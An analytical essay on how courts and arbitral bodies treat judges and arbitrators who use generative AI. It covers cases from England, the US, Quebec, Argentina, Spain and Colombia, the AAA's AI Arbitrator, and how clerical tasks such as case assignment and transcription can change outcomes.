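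Mr Justice Popplewell refused. He considered the hours relevant only as evidence of whether each arbitrator had spent long enough to form their own view. Since they had, he gave little weight to the secretary's larger total. The legal test was whether any arbitrator had given up or impaired the personal duty to decide, which requires independent judgment, reasonable diligence and attention to both sides' submissions. "Process and function are not the same," he wrote. A secretary could analyse submissions and draft procedural orders, and an arbitrator could hear the secretary's opinion on the merits without necessarily breaking the law.

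As best practice, he recommended the stricter approach of keeping the secretary away from any task that involves expressing a view on the substance of the decision. He thought such views created a real danger of inappropriate influence, perhaps more so for arbitrators without judicial experience. An arbitrator who ignores this advice may still have acted lawfully. The London Court of International Arbitration, whose rules governed the case, strengthened its guidance later that year to state that a panel may never delegate its fundamental decision-making function, as Mondaq (2017) reported.

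Practitioners disagreed about the tasks in between. In a 2012 survey quoted in the judgment, 68.8% of respondents accepted legal research by secretaries and 60.2% accepted drafting procedural orders, but only 45.2% accepted drafting parts of the award and 38.7% accepted analysing the parties' submissions. The last figure is odd, because a secretary can hardly draft much of an award without analysing the submissions. Perhaps respondents were thinking of the routine parts of an award, such as the history of the proceedings.

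Popplewell's two standards transfer to AI fairly well. An arbitrator who asks a chatbot for a chronology is giving it work that secretaries have long done. Asking it who should win ignores best practice, and is unlawful if the answer replaces the arbitrator's own judgment. Time records would still help, since a court could reasonably question an award if the arbitrator took only twenty minutes to read a 300-page file and settle the award.

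But the secretary in *P v Q* was subject to safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The parties knew who he was and had agreed to his appointment, and the chairman had worked with him for a year and presumably knew when to doubt him. An arbitrator who uses ChatGPT without telling the parties gives them no comparable protection. The London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators addressed part of this problem in its 2025 guideline on AI, which tells arbitrators not to relinquish their decision-making powers to AI and encourages them to consult the parties about using it.

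### Proving that an arbitrator relied on AI

In LaPaglia (2025), *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. LaPaglia had lost his claim that Valve, which runs the online games shop Steam, used monopoly power to overcharge him for computer games. He also complained that the arbitrator had combined his case with 22 others and excluded an important expert report.

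LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club, and wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galapagos. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year. It also contained facts that, he said, nobody had put in evidence, including a claim that the children's game Roblox was succeeding with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had.

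The last item is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can't reliably recognise machine writing. The speed also proves little, since arbitrators can draft during a hearing. The unsupported facts are better evidence, but people also bring things they half remember into their decisions. LaPaglia's real grievance about Roblox is that he had no chance to answer a fact that was never in the record, and that would be true whoever wrote the paragraph.

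The court did not decide these questions. In December 2025 it dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction because the case raised no federal question and the amount in dispute was below $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). The allegation therefore remains unproven, and the ruling is not legal authority for or against arbitrators' use of AI.

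In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award in which every legal source turned out not to exist. The arbitrator had dismissed a clinic's claim for C$1,225,000 as out of time. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Sookman (2026) traces the ruling to the principle that parties who select an arbitrator are entitled to have that arbitrator decide.

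The arbitrator gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, a trade publication. He said that he had written the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he failed to check. If that's right, he used the tool for something close to a support task after he had reached his decision. But the award cited no legal authorities except the invented ones, so without them his conclusion had no legal support. The court accepted that an award might survive "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, but annulled this one because the invented authorities were at the core of its reasoning.

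American courts might be more forgiving. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award, because the Federal Arbitration Act gives courts very few grounds to do so and they generally can't review an arbitrator's reasoning. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the harder problem of detecting excessive reliance on AI when there is no glaring mistake. Unlike the Quebec arbitrator, who left obvious evidence, an arbitrator who adopted an AI tool's view of the case and checked every citation would leave almost none.

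### An AI that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, has made AI drafting an official part of the process. It launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description on its page *AI Arbitrator*, a case proceeds like this:

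1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent must also agree to the process, and can insist on ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider nothing else.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and prepares a timeline. The parties check the summaries and comment on them.
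4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party may object.
5. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

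Suppose a builder withholds $40,000 from a roofer because the roof was three weeks late. The roofer has an email in which the builder accepted the later date. If the AI leaves the email out of its summary, the roofer can point out the omission at the third step. The roofer is better protected here than K, who may never see her summary.

The roofer's protection doesn't extend to the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, because the parties don't see either. Suppose the AI includes the email but concludes that it doesn't count because the contract requires both sides to sign any change. The roofer might have a good answer, such as that the builder had ignored that clause all year, but would first learn of the point when the case was over. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't see drafts either, but they can at least assume that the person they appointed thought of the point.

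On its website, the association describes the AI as mainly "an analytical and summarizing tool" and says that a human always decides. Under rule R-2, however, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision". The rule is more accurate, because the AI interprets the law, applies it to the evidence and proposes a result. These are decisional tasks, and Popplewell advised arbitrators not to ask a secretary to do them.

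The limit to cases decided on documents excludes disputes that turn on witness testimony or credibility (Mayer Brown, 2025). McNall relied on similar conditions to justify using AI for summaries, but he weighed the arguments himself. The association relies on them to justify having AI draft the whole award. The absence of witnesses makes that draft easier to check against the file, but the roofer's question about the contract still takes just as much judgment to decide.

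So nearly everything depends on the last step, and outsiders will struggle to find out what happens there. Under rule R-12, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any lawsuit about the case. Arbitrators have long had this kind of protection, for good reason, since losing parties would otherwise cross-examine them about every award. The protection is more troubling here because a party who suspects that the arbitrator signed an unread draft can't question the arbitrator about it, and doesn't have even the time records that the claimant in *P v Q* had.

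There was also little practical experience with the system in its first months. The association advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and costs that are 35–45% lower, but *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures from "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch. As of March 2026 the system had not produced its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026). *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that lawyers were interested but reluctant to be the first to use the system. The savings are plausible, but the figures don't show how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed result or whether they catch its mistakes.

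### Does consent move the line?

An arbitrator's authority comes largely from the parties' agreement, which weakens one of the main reasons for not letting AI decide court cases. Berlit argues that the German constitution entrusts judicial power to human beings, but this has no direct equivalent when two companies choose how to resolve a billing dispute. Amy Schmitz, another law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, notes that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include terms about AI. But she is doubtful about awards that no human signs.

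Practical reasons also favor letting the parties choose. The roofer may not be able to afford a long fight over $40,000, and a quick decision with an AI draft could be better than giving up. If the process turns out worse than the parties hoped, it mostly harms the two of them. K, by contrast, can't take her appeal elsewhere. Even if a tribunal asked for her consent to an AI draft, she might agree only because refusing meant another year of waiting.

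Some legislators don't think consent is enough. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. California's legislature passed SB 574 on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to NetForLawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026). An earlier version, quoted by the Daily Journal, barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, which would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable, in the newspaper's view. The association opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The association could argue that an arbitrator who reviews a draft has delegated nothing, but its own rule about a "preliminary decision" makes that argument awkward. Horton thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act.

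A ban goes too far for a dispute like the roofer's, but it is easier to understand if the process spreads to consumer and employment disputes. The association expects to extend the tool to both, according to Bloomberg Government, and Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree in advance to use it. A company could then put the AI process in its standard terms. LaPaglia's agreement to arbitrate was in the terms that Steam's customers accept, and probably few of them thought much about it. Someone who ticks a box to buy a game, or signs a contract to get a job, hasn't chosen an AI draft the way a builder and a roofer do when they opt in after a dispute has begun.

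Consent therefore justifies a different line for parties who choose the process after a dispute arises, know that an AI will propose the result, and could have had an ordinary arbitrator instead. They may reasonably accept more AI influence than a court should impose on K. But their consent doesn't excuse careless human review, because they agreed to an AI draft that a person would examine. If the arbitrator signs the roofer's award without reading the file, the roofer hasn't received the process both sides chose.

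## What happens when AI has written part of a judgment?

K can't take her appeal to another tribunal, but if AI wrote part of the judgment against her, she can ask a higher court to set it aside. Few courts have ruled on such a request. But judges and officials relied on other people's work long before generative AI, so a higher court would probably start with the older cases about assistants and copied reasons.

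### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without reading the evidence or considering their arguments. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agents had not had the full hearing the law required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but he allowed an examiner to take the evidence and assistants to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered and appraised it himself.

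This is close to the line courts now draw for AI, and it has the same weakness, because a judge can't assess what an assistant has left out.

The rule also proved hard to enforce. When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the enormous record to get its drift and had read the agents' briefs at home. The Supreme Court struck down his order in 1938, but mainly because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941, later in the same dispute, it added that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he reached his decision, any more than they would question a judge. The losing party can therefore rarely ask whether the decision-maker considered the evidence, even though the rule requires it.

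### Reasons copied from one side

Copying became much easier once lawyers sent judges their arguments as electronic files. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a financial trading firm had successfully sued customers over losses on their accounts. The English trial judge had written his judgment by editing the closing submissions of the firm's barrister, and about 94% of the words were the barrister's. The file's properties listed the barrister as the author. The Court of Appeal thought this was thoroughly bad practice but let the judgment stand, because the judge's changes and additions showed that he had considered the customers' case. Sir Stephen Sedley, one of the appeal judges, said that information technology had made such copying "seductively easy" and also embarrassingly easy to prove.

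The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and the trial judge awarded C$4 million, copying 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's submissions. The Supreme Court held that copying alone doesn't invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge has done the job properly, so the defendants had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge hadn't put his mind to the issues and decided them independently. They couldn't, partly because he had rejected some of the family's claims. The Supreme Court then reviewed the reasons on their merits, found several errors and upheld liability against only one doctor.

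American law is at least as tolerant. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), a trial judge announced who had won and then asked the winner's lawyer to draft detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but treated the findings as the judge's own. *Medpro v HMRC* (2025), the tax case that McNall cited when he disclosed his use of Copilot, also concerned reasons copied from a party.

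Courts commonly ask whether the reasons, read fairly and as a whole, show that the judge considered the case independently. Copying is evidence that the judge didn't, but it isn't conclusive, and the person who complains has to overcome a presumption in the judge's favour. In practice, courts look at whether the judge dealt with the losing side's main arguments, departed anywhere from the winning side's text and got the facts right.

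That worked reasonably well for copying because the loser could compare the judgment with the text it was copied from. Any changes showed that the judge had worked on the text, while a copied passage that left the loser's best point unanswered suggested that the judge had done nothing.

### Why courts accept law clerks

A judge who copies a barrister's submissions uses text written by someone who wants one side to win. Law clerks have no such interest, and courts have worried much less about judges using their drafts. Clerks at the US Supreme Court write drafts that the justices edit, and court staff called *relatores* do similar work in much of Latin America.

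Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, an article in an Argentine judicial journal, asks why a chatbot's draft should be treated differently from a clerk's. Argentine and Colombian courts have objected to AI drafts by invoking the right to a "natural judge", meaning the judge the law designated in advance, much like the German right to a lawful judge. But nobody seriously argues that a clerk's draft violates that right.

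He considers three differences between a clerk and a chatbot. A clerk is an official with a duty of confidentiality whom the court can discipline, while a chatbot is a private company's product. Unlike a clerk, who knows the file, a chatbot may know only what the judge typed. And a judge supervises a clerk's work but may paste in a chatbot's output without checking it. He thinks none of these differences is decisive, because judges also take arguments from textbooks, clerks make mistakes too, and some judges sign their clerks' drafts unread. The second difference has also shrunk, since a judge can now upload the whole file, as one Spanish judge did.

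He also rejects the deeper objection that a clerk reasons while a chatbot only generates plausible text. He argues that the right to a natural judge requires the judge who signs a draft to take responsibility for its reasoning and be able to defend it, whether or not the drafter understood it. For him, the test is therefore whether anyone can verify that the judge examined the draft critically. A clerk's formal appointment and supervision at least make that possible, whereas a judge who privately uses a chatbot leaves nothing to check.

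This is mostly convincing, but the comparison makes AI look slightly better than it is. A good clerk who can't make the reasons coherent can tell the judge, whereas a chatbot told to write reasons for dismissing K's appeal will usually write them. The judge could also ask it for objections, but would have to think of doing so.

There are also limits on what clerks may do. The code of criminal procedure in Chubut, a province in southern Argentina, prohibits judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinate staff and invalidates anything the staff do under such a delegation. A clerk there may draft a judgment but may not decide the case. It is hard to tell from the finished document whether a clerk only drafted it or also decided the case, and the same problem arises with the tribunal secretaries whom arbitrators use.

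### "Ready to copy and paste"

In June 2025, Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge in Esquel, Chubut, sentenced Raúl Payalef to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and US$400. The case depended heavily on video from nearby security cameras. A police officer said he recognised Payalef in it, and a forensic expert compared the images with photographs of Payalef and his car. The defence wanted the officer's and expert's reports excluded because it had seen no formal record of how the police extracted the video, and the expert's report was dated five days after the examination date the defence had been given.

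Richeri rejected both objections in part IV of his judgment. He had forgotten to delete a line just above that part, which read: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence challenged the evidence and the sentence on appeal, not the use of AI. The appeal judges found the line themselves while checking how Richeri had answered the objections. In October 2025 the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before another judge (*Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

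Chubut's courts had adopted binding guidelines that allow judges to use generative AI for drafts and summaries. The guidelines prohibit judges from delegating decisions to it and require them to review its output and protect personal data. So the three appeal judges couldn't object to the mere use of AI, and each gave slightly different reasons for the annulment.

Carina Estefanía emphasised that Richeri hadn't recorded his use of AI, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. She thought he had probably delegated the decision, and that he plainly hadn't supervised the tool properly, since he had signed its message along with its text. Martín Zacchino considered whether a subordinate might have written the line, but dismissed the idea because Richeri had no such staff and the line was in the neutral Spanish typical of chatbots. (An Argentine would more naturally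 write "acá tenés" than "aquí tienes".) But he couldn't tell whether the tool had tidied up the judge's own reasoning or invented the solution, and he thought this uncertainty made the judgment void. Removing the citations made things worse, because nobody could check the sources.

Hernán Dal Verme compared reasons of unknown origin to bare assertion, which the province's code doesn't accept as reasoning. He also asked whether the tool had information about Payalef's earlier convictions for property crimes, and whether that could have biased its answer about the evidence. He looked in Richeri's oral verdict for a way to save the judgment, but found only an unexplained statement that the evidence was valid.

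The judges annulled the conviction because they couldn't rule out that Richeri had delegated the decision, but none of them found that he had. Dal Verme expressly left that question for the province's highest court to investigate as a disciplinary matter.

The prosecutors appealed, and in March 2026 the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, reversed the annulment. It held that a higher court reviews the reasons a judge has expressed, not the process that produced them. A judge's deliberation is secret, and making judges account for the materials they used would threaten their independence. The guidelines are binding, but a breach voids a judgment only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The fact that nobody could reconstruct how Richeri wrote part IV did not prove either.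 The tribunal sent the case back to the appeal court for different judges to decide the defence's original complaints.

The tribunal was right that the appeal court had treated a suspicion as grounds for annulment. Under the earlier ruling, a judge who had used AI only to shorten his own sentences could have had the whole judgment annulled for not mentioning it. But a defendant who has to prove concrete harm needs to know what the AI did, and the tribunal held that the judge doesn't have to tell him. It also required human control to be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment, but Payalef has no obvious way to enforce that duty.

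One detail in part IV could still help him. That part says the video was "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino noticed that the prosecution never played it at the trial. Either the AI or Richeri may have introduced the mistake. Under the higher court's approach, the new appeal judges can treat it as an error in the expressed reasons, whoever wrote them.

### A Spanish fine for disclosure

A similar slip exposed a judge on a Spanish provincial court. He had uploaded the whole case file to ChatGPT, used it to draft a judgment and left some of his queries in the text. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), the official in charge of disciplinary cases accused him of evading his judicial function by presenting a judgment that only appeared to contain reasons. The official proposed fifteen days' suspension and a €501 fine. The prosecutor's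 office wanted to drop the case because it saw no disciplinary offence.

The disciplinary panel of Spain's Consejo General del Poder Judicial fined a judge who had used ChatGPT in a judgment €1,000 for revealing case information. It found that AI had aided him, not replaced him. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reported that the decision was by majority. The fine rested on a general rule against improper disclosure that doesn't mention AI. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) emphasises that the offence was disclosure, not the use of AI itself.

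There would have been no ground for the fine if he had put the same questions to a secure official tool, even though the draft might have been identical. The case is therefore a poor precedent on delegation, but it shows that data protection rules can catch conduct that is otherwise hard to classify. Whether someone uploaded data is a yes-or-no question, whereas the difference between AI aiding a judge and replacing one is a matter of degree.

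OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the judge failed to tell his colleagues. Spain's provincial courts usually decide in panels, and one member drafts for the others. The other judges may reasonably assume that the drafter has studied the file and that the views in the draft are his own, so they may check it less carefully than they would check a chatbot's draft.

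The fine did nothing for the parties to the case. Spain's Instruction 2/2026 covers what judges may do with AI, but the country has no express procedural rule on whether misuse invalidates a judgment, according to *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, an El Derecho forum for Spanish lawyers and judges. Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, a contributor, observes that the response so far has mostly been to punish people. A litigant in a similar case would therefore have to rely on the general law about adequate reasons, as Payalef did.

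### The Colombian judge who disclosed everything

In Colombia, the mother of an autistic boy asked the courts to exempt him from fees for his therapy. On appeal, a judge ruled in the boy's favour and included in the judgment the questions he had asked ChatGPT about the rights of autistic children, along with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from paying for therapy, which was more or less what the judge had to decide.

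The Constitutional Court chose to review the case because the judge had used ChatGPT. In ruling T-323/2024, it stated that a decision without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, and that ChatGPT's answers aren't a source of law. When the court asked the judge what he had done, he replied that he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT, which he had used as another working tool. The court believed him, found that he had not delegated the decision, and left the result in place.

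It makes sense to ask whether a judge decided before consulting the chatbot, because a judge who has already decided can compare its answer with their own view, much as Birss does with summaries of documents he has read. But Giammalva Bonfigli points out that nobody can verify the order, and that any judge who knows the test can claim to have decided first. In his view, the disclosure showed good faith but couldn't show whether the decision came first.

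The disclosure was still useful because the boy's insurer could read ChatGPT's exact answers to the judge and argue that they were wrong. Payalef's lawyer, by contrast, had only one stray sentence to work from.

### Errors, immunity and a warning in the United States

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after lawyers found serious mistakes in them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reported that both rulings contained invented citations, which neither judge had caught. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case after an intern used ChatGPT for research. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order in a dispute over a state law on diversity programmes in schools after a law clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft it. The judges explained what had happened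 in letters after Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about the errors.

The clerk comparison is not hypothetical here, because the judges received the AI's text from their own staff. They may have thought they were reviewing a person's work, and so looked for mistakes an intern would make, such as a missed argument or a clumsy paragraph, rather than for a made-up case.

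False content can also reach a judge who uses no AI and whose staff use none. Volokh (2026), in *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*, describes *H.C. v. Contreras*, in which a trial judge relied on a non-existent case from one side's filing, even though the opposing lawyer had promptly pointed out the error. As in *Crinion*, the judge took material from a party, but here the material was false.

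The broadest accusation of delegation came from T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer who represented himself in a family dispute in Nevada. He sued the state judge, Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to rule on his case, without any human thought. Judges in the US are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling without human thought isn't a judicial act.

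A federal court dismissed his suit in August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that this ruling concerned a case before the judge. The court considered the kind of act, not the thinking behind it. The majority in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, took almost the opposite approach.

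The case shows very little about AI. As Berman notes, no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Phillips had brought at least nine earlier federal cases over state court matters without success, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). The court also did not approve of the conduct he alleged. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the ruling doesn't settle whether the judge used AI or whether such use is lawful. Immunity protects a judge from being sued personally, but the loser can still appeal the judgment.

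In February 2026, a federal appeal court noted that the trial judge in a Texas election case had told the *Wall Street Journal* how he used AI as an adjunct to his work on a case of that kind. The appeal judges weren't sure it was the same case, but they warned that AI mustn't replace legal judgment and that the public mustn't think federal judges outsource their work, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Public trust is a fair concern, but another judge could easily conclude from this warning that it's safer not to discuss using AI.

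### What the authorities objected to

| Case | AI's role | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esquel appeal court, 2025 | Re-edited the part that upheld key evidence | Conviction annulled | Secrecy, which left delegation possible |
| Chubut's highest court, 2026 | The same | Annulment reversed; appeal continues | None sufficient to void the judgment |
| Spain, 2026 | Drafted a judgment from the uploaded file | €1,000 fine | Disclosure of case data |
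| Colombia, 2024 | Answered legal questions printed in the judgment | Result left in place | None, because the judge said he had decided first |
| Neals and Wingate, 2025 | Helped staff with research or drafting | Documents withdrawn | False content |
| *Phillips v. Parlade*, 2026 | Allegedly made the whole ruling | Lawsuit dismissed | None, because of immunity |

None of the courts or panels discussed here found as a fact that a judge had let AI decide a case. The Esquel appeal court came closest, and its ruling stood for five months. The Quebec court that annulled an arbitrator's award described the problem as delegation, but the evidence it relied on was the invented sources.

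Authorities may prefer the objections they can prove. Anyone can look up a citation, and an upload to ChatGPT is a definite event, but proving delegation requires showing what happened in the judge's head. Outright delegation may also be rare, and most of these judges may have only been careless. The cases can't show which explanation is right, because they came to light through leftover text, false citations or the judge's own disclosure, and a judge who delegated carefully would have avoided all three.

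### A fluent draft that leaves no trace

Suppose two judges each dismiss an appeal like K's. The first reads the whole file, thinks about it for a week and concludes that the appellant is lying, but forgets to deal with the hospital in his reasons. The second uploads the file to an AI, asks for reasons to dismiss the appeal and signs the draft. The draft does deal with the hospital, stating that other relatives could have looked after the appellant's father and that a person who really feared arrest would have left him with them.

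A higher court applying the independent-mind test would probably set aside the first judgment and uphold the second. That may be the right result if the court cares only about the quality of the reasons. But the test gives the wrong answer in both cases about who decided.

The test used to work better because good reasons were difficult to write without thinking about the case. A judge who dealt with the loser's best argument had almost certainly read it. A generative tool can produce an answer to every argument in the file within a minute, so an answer is no longer much evidence that the judge considered anything. K also couldn't compare the judgment with the AI's draft, as the customers in *Crinion* could with the barrister's submissions, because K would have no copy of the draft and might not know it existed.

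Better software also removes the kind of traces found in the decided cases. A drafting tool inside a word processor needn't add a line about copying and pasting, and a tool that checks its citations against a database won't invent many cases. The judge may then sign a cleaner judgment without having done any more of the thinking. Giammalva Bonfigli makes a similar point about Esquel, where a judge was caught under the requirement of a traceable record because he was careless. He thinks such a requirement is still worth having, because it would make it harder to delegate in secret.

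The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut limits review to the reasons a judge expresses, which comes fairly close to saying that AI's part in writing a judgment doesn't matter if the reasons are sound. That position is reasonable for a question with one right answer, such as whether K filed her appeal in time. It's much weaker for credibility, because a tool could use the same transcript to write equally fluent reasons for believing K, starting with the fact that people in danger often do stay for a sick parent. If good reasons exist for either result, the reasons given can't show that the judge chose between the results, and the law reserves that choice for the judge.

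A higher court could ask the judge directly, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did. Asking at least addresses delegation itself rather than an easier substitute. But the rule from the later *Morgan* cases generally prevents American courts from asking, and Chubut's highest court treats deliberation as secret. There are good reasons for such rules and for the similar protection that arbitrators have.

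Even an honest answer might be wrong. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, discuss the risk that AI assistance turns into delegation without the judge noticing. Piñeiro Vilas proposes that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", a judge's actual ability to form their own view. A judge who read the AI's draft first might sincerely testify that she had considered K's explanation and rejected it. She would remember agreeing with the paragraph about the relatives, but she couldn't know whether she would have thought of it herself, or believed K, if she had read the transcript first.

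## How can clerical work change the outcome of a case?

Before K's judge starts reading, a clerk or a program has chosen the judge, translated K's words into English and summarized her interview, and may have decided how closely her file should be examined. In a case about money, someone has also added up the figures. Each of these tasks can change the outcome, though none requires an opinion on who should win. The evidence for this is very uneven, covering hundreds of thousands of decisions for the choice of judge but only one judgment for arithmetic.

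### Choosing the judge

Assigning cases is probably the most powerful clerical task, and it can change a result even when nobody makes a mistake. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges. Colombians who applied for asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. The study also found almost as much variation among the officials who decide some claims before they reach a court. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%.

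If a clerk had moved 100 similar Colombian cases from the first Miami judge to the second, about 83 more people would have won asylum, even with both judges deciding cases as they already did.

Newer figures look similar. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a US non-profit that analyses government data, compares individual judges' asylum grant rates over about six years. The rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. New York's range was already about as wide in 2007, when, according to TRAC, one judge denied 91.6% of claims and another denied 9.5%.

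These ranges exaggerate the judges' influence. A judge who mostly hears detained people without lawyers will deny more claims than a colleague in the same court who does not, whatever their views on asylum. The Miami comparison is better because it holds the court and the applicants' nationality constant, though not the quality of their lawyers.

The gap may also have narrowed. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, and when nearly every applicant loses, the choice of judge can't matter as much. Only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had been on the bench before President Trump returned to office. A range that covers six years is therefore a poor guide to an applicant's chances this month, but it is still good evidence that the choice of judge can matter enormously.

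A random draw stops anyone from choosing a judge to get a particular result, although it doesn't make judges agree with each other. Poland tried to prevent such choices with software that draws judges for cases, known by its Polish initials, SLPS. The program needs no AI and its task sounds clerical, but it has caused years of argument.

According to DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information*, Poland's state auditor found that the project had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit. A Warsaw court had refused in 2018 to treat the algorithm as public information. The justice ministry later published a 46-page description of it, but an engineer quoted by Moje Państwo, a Polish transparency website, pointed out that the public would also need to see the source of the random numbers and the inputs, such as the list of judges and the share of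 cases each should receive. If someone secretly set four of five judges' shares to zero, even a fair draw would assign every case to the fifth.

In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that judges called the system the "ziobrolotek", a pun on a lottery and the name of former minister Zbigniew Ziobro. 300polityka's *Żurek* (2025) quotes him as saying they used the name because one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. This remains an allegation, because he attributed the claim to unnamed IT specialists while defending his own replacement for the system.

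His replacement system also has an obvious weakness, because in cases with three judges, a person now chooses two of them, who hold a majority of the votes. The software draws only the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case for the panel. Żurek said that the head of the court's department would choose the other two under a clear procedure. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) describes the choice as a discretionary power of court chairmen, whom the ministry selects. On either account, people can now see who makes the choice.

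The EU's Court of Justice considered the software in October 2026. The case concerned judges who received cases through the software after the original judge had asked to be released. According to EU Law Radar, the court was asked, among other things, whether the trial was fair if nobody could inspect the source code or find out how vulnerable the tool was to errors and manipulation. The court held that the judges still formed an independent tribunal established by law, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), but it also wanted the system to run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. The court's view of assignment is more cautious than the European Commission's, which puts software that assigns cases by workload outside the high-risk category.

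### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems make far fewer errors, so those rates are out of date. The gap is the more useful finding, because an average for all speakers would have hidden it.

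A word error rate is also a poor measure of damage. A missing "um" and a missing "not" count equally, though dropping "not" turns "I could not go home" into its opposite. K's 50-page transcript might contain 15,000 words, so an error rate of 1% would mean 150 mistakes. Perhaps none would matter, or one might change "hospital" to "hospitality" and confuse the judge about what K said about K's father.

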